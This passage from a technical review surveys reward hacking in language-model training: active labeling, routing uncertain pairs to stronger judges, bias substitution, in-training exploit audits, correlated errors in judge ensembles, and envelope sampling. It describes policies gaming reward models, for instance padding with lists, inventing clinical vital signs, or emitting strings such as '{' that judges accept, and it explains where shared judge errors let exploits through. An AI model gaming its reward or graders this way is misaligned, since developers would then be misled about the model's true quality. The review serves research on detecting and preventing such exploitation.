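One reason may be that the widest disagreement isn't always the most useful to resolve. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a label is more useful when it could change which answer ranks higher. Suppose the first answer leads by between 1 and 5 points in one pair and by between −0.5 and 0.7 in another. The range is wider in the first pair, but only in the second could a label change the ranking, so the second is more useful to label. Their methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones on real preference data. They tested the reward model's accuracy and its use in best-of-n selection, but not exploitation during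 training. When a policy is being trained, the size of a lead can matter even if the ranking is settled, because a larger reward pushes the policy more strongly toward the behavior that earned it.

### How many labels this saves

The largest reported reduction in labels for a language model comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues' *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter model and simulated the labelers with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. A network with 100 small output layers, or heads, made 100 predictions for each pair, and the simulated labeler judged the pair whose predictions varied most. They updated both the policy and the reward model used to train it after every 64 prompts.

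In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice depends on which answer is right.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a policy trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate from fitted curves that a million labels would be as effective as a billion with ordinary training. Choosing which pairs to label accounts for only part of the reduction, because versions that chose pairs at random but kept updating the reward model also did much better than ordinary training.

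The study measured label efficiency, not exploitation. The simulated labeler compared each policy with the original model, and its preferences served as the gold reward, but the results don't compare the gold reward with the proxy reward. Earlier methods of this kind eventually collapsed as updates continued, which could have been exploitation or just instability. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented the collapse.

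Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, show that in navigation and movement tasks, uncertainty alone can be a poor guide to which states to label with rewards. They start with a fixed record of an agent's behavior that contains no rewards. The reward model may be uncertain about a corner of a maze that no good route passes through, and a label there won't improve the policy. Their method, SURE, therefore multiplies a measure of how uncertain the reward is by a measure of how likely the state is to lead to places that currently look valuable.

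The table shows the share of states they had to label to reach 95% of the performance possible with every state labeled.

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the large maze, choosing by uncertainty alone took 18.6 times as many labels as SURE and was hardly better than choosing at random. In a fourth task, SURE needed 3.17%. These results are also about label efficiency. The agent never gathers new experience during training, so it has little chance to find an exploit that isn't already in the recorded data. Still, labeling where a good policy will go probably helps with language models too, since errors in labeling answers that the policy never writes do no harm.

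### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

The same measure of uncertainty can be used to choose which of two judges scores an answer. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a fast 8-billion-parameter reward model with a slow reasoning judge, DeepSeek-R1. The reward model compares two answers and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If the distance is above a threshold, R1 compares the answers instead.

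They use distance because a reward model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The pair may be unlike anything in its training data, in which case a stronger judge can help. Or the two answers may be about equally good, and then the choice will be just as close for a stronger judge.

On RM-Bench, a test that checks whether a judge is misled by style, accuracy rose as more pairs went to R1:

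| Pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending R1 the most uncertain 44% of pairs achieved about 69% of the improvement from sending all of them, in 53% of the time. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs achieved about 45% of the improvement and was slightly faster, because R1 takes longer on difficult pairs.

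The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs. It was 28.5% when R1 judged a similar number of randomly chosen pairs. They report only final benchmark scores, not the gold reward during training, so the experiment can't show whether routing delays exploitation.

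The reward model also never learned from R1's judgments. If it overrates a phrase in pairs that resemble its training data, it will repeat the mistake every time, and those pairs will never be sent to R1. Xu and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on the uncertain pairs, which would turn routing into active learning.

### Errors that the reward model is sure about

In the worked example, the third pair had the lowest variance, so the developer would be least likely to label it. All three models scored the wrong answer much higher because of a phrase they had learned to reward. A label would have shifted each model's score difference by about 0.95, a bigger correction than any model would get from the second pair. Choosing pairs by disagreement therefore misses the errors the whole ensemble shares, which are the ones a policy can exploit most reliably.

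Such errors are likely when the models have a lot in common. For instance, the 100 heads in the study by Asghari and colleagues all use the same network's output and are trained on the same labels. Distance from the training data is a better warning when the exploit is a strange string, because it can show that an answer is unusual even when the reward model is confident about the score. It won't help with a bias that comes from the training data, such as a preference for long answers.

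*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts confident errors. Each answer gets a range of plausible rewards, and the model counts as confident about which of two answers is better if their ranges don't overlap. The *confident false rate* is the share of all comparisons on which the model is both confident and wrong. To catch the errors that a policy exploits, the test would have to include answers from the policy being trained.

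A simple precaution is to use part of the label budget on a random sample of the policy's current answers. If 10% of those answers use an exploit, about 18 of every 100 random comparisons will pair an answer that uses it with one that doesn't, however confident the reward model is. Random labels are much less useful while the exploit is rare, but a rare exploit also does less damage.

Another option is to compare the policy's behavior with that of a trusted alternative. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) did this for hand-written reward functions. One rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, and the cars learned to block a highway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. In each round, a simulated labeler compared the trained policy's behavior with that of a reference policy, such as one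 that imitates human drivers. Because the comparison uses the trained policy's current behavior, it will probably include any exploit the policy has found.

The method then learns a correction to add to the original reward. The correction stays close to zero for pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. For pairs it ranks wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the rejected behavior rather than raise it for the preferred one. This suits reward hacking, which usually occurs because the reward for a bad behavior is too high.

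Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured exploitation, which the studies of label savings did not, by scoring every policy on the true reward in tasks known for reward hacking. In all four tasks (traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a small grid world), their method matched or beat every alternative, including two that chose comparisons by uncertainty. When they gave one of these two the same rule for learning the correction, it still needed more comparisons than their method in every task except traffic, so the choice of comparisons mattered apart from the learning rule.

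The results come from simulated preferences and three runs per method, and none of the tasks involved language. In the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse when training against the repaired reward ran longer than training had during the repair process.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Even if a developer finds and corrects an error, the policy may exploit a different one. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a policy's first exploit, another replaced it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible version, in which correcting a bias toward one feature of the answers strengthens the policy's drift toward another.

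The experiment used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model. A length penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
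| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and lowered its accuracy on trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change with the penalty, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success.

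Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by linking length to confidence. Hedges make an answer longer, and reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident, so dropping the hedges both reduces the length penalty and raises the reward model's score. This is plausible, but the penalty might also have lowered accuracy more directly by leaving the model less room to work out an answer.

A small calculation shows how a correction to one feature can affect another. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length and its confidence, each measured in standard deviations. Among the starting policy's answers both are normally distributed, with a correlation of c. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best possible policy raises average confidence by

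1 + c

The 1 comes from the reward for confidence itself, and c comes from the reward for length, which also favors any feature that correlates with length. If the developer removes the reward for length, average confidence rises by exactly 1.

If confident answers tend to be shorter (c = −0.5), removing the length bias doubles the rise in confidence from 0.5 to 1, because the preference for long answers had been reducing it. If confident answers tend to be longer (c = 0.5), the same correction reduces the rise from 1.5 to 1. The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases, and only the starting policy differs.

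Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can therefore mislead. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers the true reward, even if the set includes the true reward of every answer. As in the calculation, their proof varies only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same.

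They also retested a published method for removing length bias from five reward models. On one set of answers, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. When one corrected model picked the best of several answers to grade-school math problems, accuracy dropped by 3.6 points.

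Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reports enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies, and then measuring the true quality of the answers along with their length, confidence and sycophancy. Such a test can still miss a shift toward an unmeasured feature.

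### Looking for new exploits while training runs

Because correcting one exploit can push the policy toward another, some developers keep searching for exploits throughout training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second language model reads the policy's recent answers, looks for new signs of reward hacking and adds each one to a list of criteria. A judge then checks later answers against the list, and answers that match lose reward. The search runs in the background while training continues. The method needs no human labels and doesn't depend on the reward model's uncertainty, but it can find only exploits that the second model recognizes.

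*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models trained as agents, describes a similar routine in a large training run. Before training, the developers used agents to search the tasks for shortcuts and closed the ones they found. Because a changing policy can find shortcuts that the first search missed, they also audited the policy's work regularly during training and used the results to repair the tasks. When a grader confirmed that an attempt was a hack, the attempt's reward became zero before the algorithm computed the group's advantages.

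The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. That figure includes only the hacks that the grader detected, so an exploit it missed would have kept its reward and not been counted.

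## Scoring with several judges and penalizing disagreement

A developer can also have several judges score each answer, so that an exploit earns a high reward only if it fools enough of them. Combining five scores removes most of an error that only one judge makes, but none of an error that all five share. The benefit therefore depends on how much the judges' mistakes differ, and language models make many of the same mistakes.

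### Three ways to combine scores

The simplest combined reward is the *mean* of the scores. A more cautious developer can use the *minimum*, so that an answer is worth only what its harshest judge gives it. A compromise is to subtract a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ × variance

where the variance is taken over the judges' scores for that answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies the three rules to four made-up answers, each scored by five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

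| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 0 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| Good but unusual answer | 2 | 0.5, 1, 2.5, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.45 |

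If one model overrates an exploit by enough, the mean still ranks the exploit above an ordinary good answer, while the other two rules rank the exploit last. None of the three rules helps against the exploit that all five models overrate. The minimum also ranks the best answer below the ordinary one.

With accept-or-reject verdicts, the mean is the share m of judges that accept, and the minimum is 1 only if every judge accepts. The variance is m(1 − m), so subtracting it from the mean with λ = 1 gives a penalized reward of m². An answer accepted by one of five judges gets 0.04, and an answer accepted by four of the five gets 0.64.

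The scores must also be on the same scale. A reward model trained on preference labels learns only the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 to all of those scores would fit the labels equally well. Without a shared scale, a model whose scores happen to run low would always supply the minimum, and the other four would have no effect.

### The first systematic test

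Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules in a setup like the one Gao and colleagues used. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels because human labelers often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five proxies that started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same labels. The proxies differed only in the random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data.

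In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, scoring by the judges' minimum or with a variance penalty showed no overoptimization. Scoring by their mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Coste and colleagues found that the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization under PPO, and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. Four or five proxies worked better than three, with little difference between four and five.

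With noisy labels, the variance between the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean learns to give answers that some proxies overrate.

### Exploits that fool every member

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came to a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained network with ensembles built from separately pretrained ones.

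All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they differed on the answers that optimization favors. When one model picked the best of several answers, models built on the same pretrained network also tended to overrate its choice, while models built on other networks scored it much lower. The labels don't determine how to score unfamiliar answers, so a reward model relies on what it learned in pretraining, which is the same for models built on the same network.

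Ensembles did better when their reward models were pretrained separately. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the untrained policy's summaries 90.0% of the time using separately pretrained ensembles, 87.3% using ensembles with shared pretraining, and 85.3% using a single model. Under PPO, the gold reward fell most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

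Even so, several exploits survived in the separately pretrained ensembles:

- A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, whether labelers had preferred them or not.
- A policy trained to summarize well wrote summaries twice as long and copied about twice as much text from the original.
- A policy trained to summarize factually wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

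Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from the training data.

The choice of rule mattered little in this study. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on one summarization task. Model size may therefore explain why conservative rules did so well for Coste and colleagues, whose main results come from reward models with only 44 million parameters. Small models trained on noisy labels probably make more errors that the other models don't share, and a penalty for disagreement catches those errors.

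### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used a single network with three output heads and took the lowest of the three scores. In PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this *multi-head* ensemble led to about the same gold reward as three separate models. It used less memory and needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

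Ensembles of heads save compute by sharing almost all of the network, so an error in the shared part reaches every head. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes another design that saves compute, cites a comparison in which ensembles of small add-on modules (LoRA adapters) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. Other designs average the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model but leaves no disagreement to penalize.

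### What independence is worth

Suppose five judges each accept a bad pattern 30% of the time, and an answer earns a reward only if all five accept it. If their errors are independent, all five accept the pattern 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If instead four fifths of each judge's errors have a common cause, so that the judges make them together, all five accept the pattern on 24% of problems. The remaining errors almost never coincide, so they barely raise that rate.

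The exposure formula from Lyu and colleagues converts these rates into a rough estimate of the delay before exploitation. The next table assumes that the policy writes the pattern in 2.5% of its answers, that the judges score 256 answers per step, and that exploitation takes off after 300 rewards.

| Judges | Pattern accepted | Rewards per step | Steps to 300 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 1.92 | 156 |
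| Five, independent errors | 0.24% | 0.016 | about 19,300 |
| Five, four fifths of errors shared | 24% | 1.54 | 195 |

Five independent judges delay exploitation by a factor of more than 120, while five that share most of their errors delay it by 25%.

The judges' independence can also determine whether exploitation happens at all, because under GRPO a pattern spreads only if it passes more often than the policy's typical answer. If the panel accepts 15% of all answers, training removes a pattern that passes 0.24% of the time but spreads one that passes 24% of the time.

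If a reward requires every judge to accept an answer, a pattern can't pass more often than it does with the judge that accepts it least often, however correlated the judges are. Two flawed judges could therefore limit different exploits. Lyu and colleagues measured how often individual judges accept known exploits. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and "Thought process:" on 3.2%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted them on 13% and 37%. If both judges had to accept, "{" could pass on at most 13% of problems and "Thought process:" on at most 3.2%. Nobody trained a policy on this pair, but the example suggests choosing judges by testing them on exploits instead of ordinary answers.

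### How independent language models are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in a panel of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the answer chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

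If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli found φ = 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no panel of any size could exceed about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the judges erred independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

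Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the correlation, which averaged 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though this estimate treats annotators as interchangeable.

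Some of the disputed sentence pairs are ambiguous, so not every shared "error" is clearly a mistake. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers.

In the simple model of common and separate errors, all five judges would accept the bad pattern about 14% of the time if the correlation were 0.39, which would roughly double the time to exploitation. This estimate is rough because correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often a whole panel fails, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out. Suppose two judges each accept a pattern half the time, independently of each other. If a third accepts it exactly when the first two agree, every pair of judges is uncorrelated, yet all three accept the pattern 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all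 three were independent. If the third instead accepts it only when the first two disagree, the pairs are still uncorrelated, but the three never all accept it.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, that study found that all 17 models got the same 5.2% of problems wrong, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard model based on pairwise correlations. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it found no question that every model got wrong. A developer should therefore measure directly how often all the judges accept the same exploit, using the exploits of concern.

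Using better models as judges may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

### What a panel costs

Scoring each answer with five judges takes five queries, so a run like those of Lyu and colleagues would take 384,000 queries instead of 76,800. If the reward requires every judge to accept, the developer can query them one at a time and stop at the first rejection. When the first judge accepts 20% of answers, this takes at most 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 queries per answer on average. Calculating the mean or the variance penalty requires all five scores.

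Requiring unanimity also rejects more right answers. If each judge accepts 95% of right answers and the judges wrongly reject answers independently of one another, all five will accept only 77% of them. Youden's index, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, can be used to check when this is worthwhile. Suppose the 30% acceptance rate from the earlier example applies to wrong answers in general.

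| Rule | Wrongful acceptances independent | Four fifths of them shared |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| All five must accept | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Three of five must accept | 0.84 | 0.76 |

When judges mostly share their wrongful acceptances but not their wrongful rejections, requiring unanimous acceptance is worse than using a single judge by this measure. A majority vote does better, but it prevents almost none of the shared errors.

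Judges' wrongful rejections can also be correlated, so that they reject the same answers, as they did in the five-judge majority vote that Yue and Vance tested.

### Agreement is not accuracy

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Models that answer questions also make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

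Agreement among one model's own answers can mislead in the same way. Yue and Vance trained some policies without any judge. They drew 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 of the 32 matched it. On average, this worked almost as well as training with an answer key. It did worst with Qwen on one set of trivia questions, where even answers shared by 29 of the 32 samples were right only about half the time.

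Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, its true quality could be 8, or it could be 5 with every judge overrating it by 3 points. The scores are identical either way, so only outside evidence can show which is true.

If each judge's error is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, averaging k judges divides the variance of the separate part by k and leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between the judges measures only the separate part, so penalizing it acts on the errors that averaging already reduces.

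Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the winner of a best-of-n selection can be overrated, assuming that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. If the judges have no overall bias on the prompt, the average overstatement is at most

√( 2v log n )

where v is the variance of the error in the panel's mean score. A panel worth m independent votes has 1/m of a single judge's variance, so it can choose from nᵐ answers under the same bound that one judge has with n. Five independent judges could choose from 10 billion answers under the bound that applies to one judge choosing from 100. With a correlation of 0.39, five judges are worth 1.95 votes, and the number is about 8,000. This is still a large gain, but a blind spot that produces rare, extreme errors would break the assumption behind it.

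Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem. Combining the five models' scores raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement, clearly beat the plain mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could easily have missed small differences between these methods.

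### Envelope sampling

Correcting an error that every judge shares takes trusted labels, and disagreement between the judges can't identify which answers to label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes *envelope sampling*, which chooses answers for labeling without relying on disagreement. The method corrects a single judge before training, but it would apply equally to a panel's combined score.

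A random sample of the untrained policy's answers rarely includes the ones that the judge badly overrates. A policy trained against the uncorrected judge writes them often but may concentrate on a few kinds and miss others. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider every reward function within a set distance of the judge's scores, and the best policy for each one under a KL penalty. For each possible answer, they take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. They rescale these values to add up to 1 and draw answers to label from the resulting distribution, which they call the *envelope*.

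The reason for this choice is a bound on what the policy loses by training on the corrected judge instead of the true reward:

loss ≤ C × V / (2β)

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution used for labeling. C is the largest factor by which any of the policies could favor an answer relative to that distribution. C is very large if a policy might often write an answer that the labelers would almost never see. The envelope makes C as small as possible.

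The developer first trains a policy against the uncorrected judge and samples the policy's answers. The less often this policy writes an answer, the more likely the developer is to send it to the labelers. The developer then uses the labels to correct the judge and trains the original policy again.

One experiment used trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The policy could give only the right answer or the user's, so the researchers could compute the result of training exactly. The policy was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and optimizing it against a judge that favored agreeing with the user raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the policy's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labeling every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, but more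 than 14,000 from the ordinary policy.

The other experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored completeness and gave credit for recorded vital signs, so a policy could raise its score by inventing them. Another model rewrote the judge's criteria after seeing eight labeled notes. When the eight were ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after training. When the eight came from the envelope, that share fell to 1.0%, and overall quality was slightly higher than before training.

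The theory assumes that the judge's scores are already fairly close to the true reward, which a developer usually can't check. The labels and quality ratings for the clinical notes came from GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, instead of physicians. If GPT-5.6 Terra shared an error with the judge, the labels would not have corrected it and the ratings would not have shown it.
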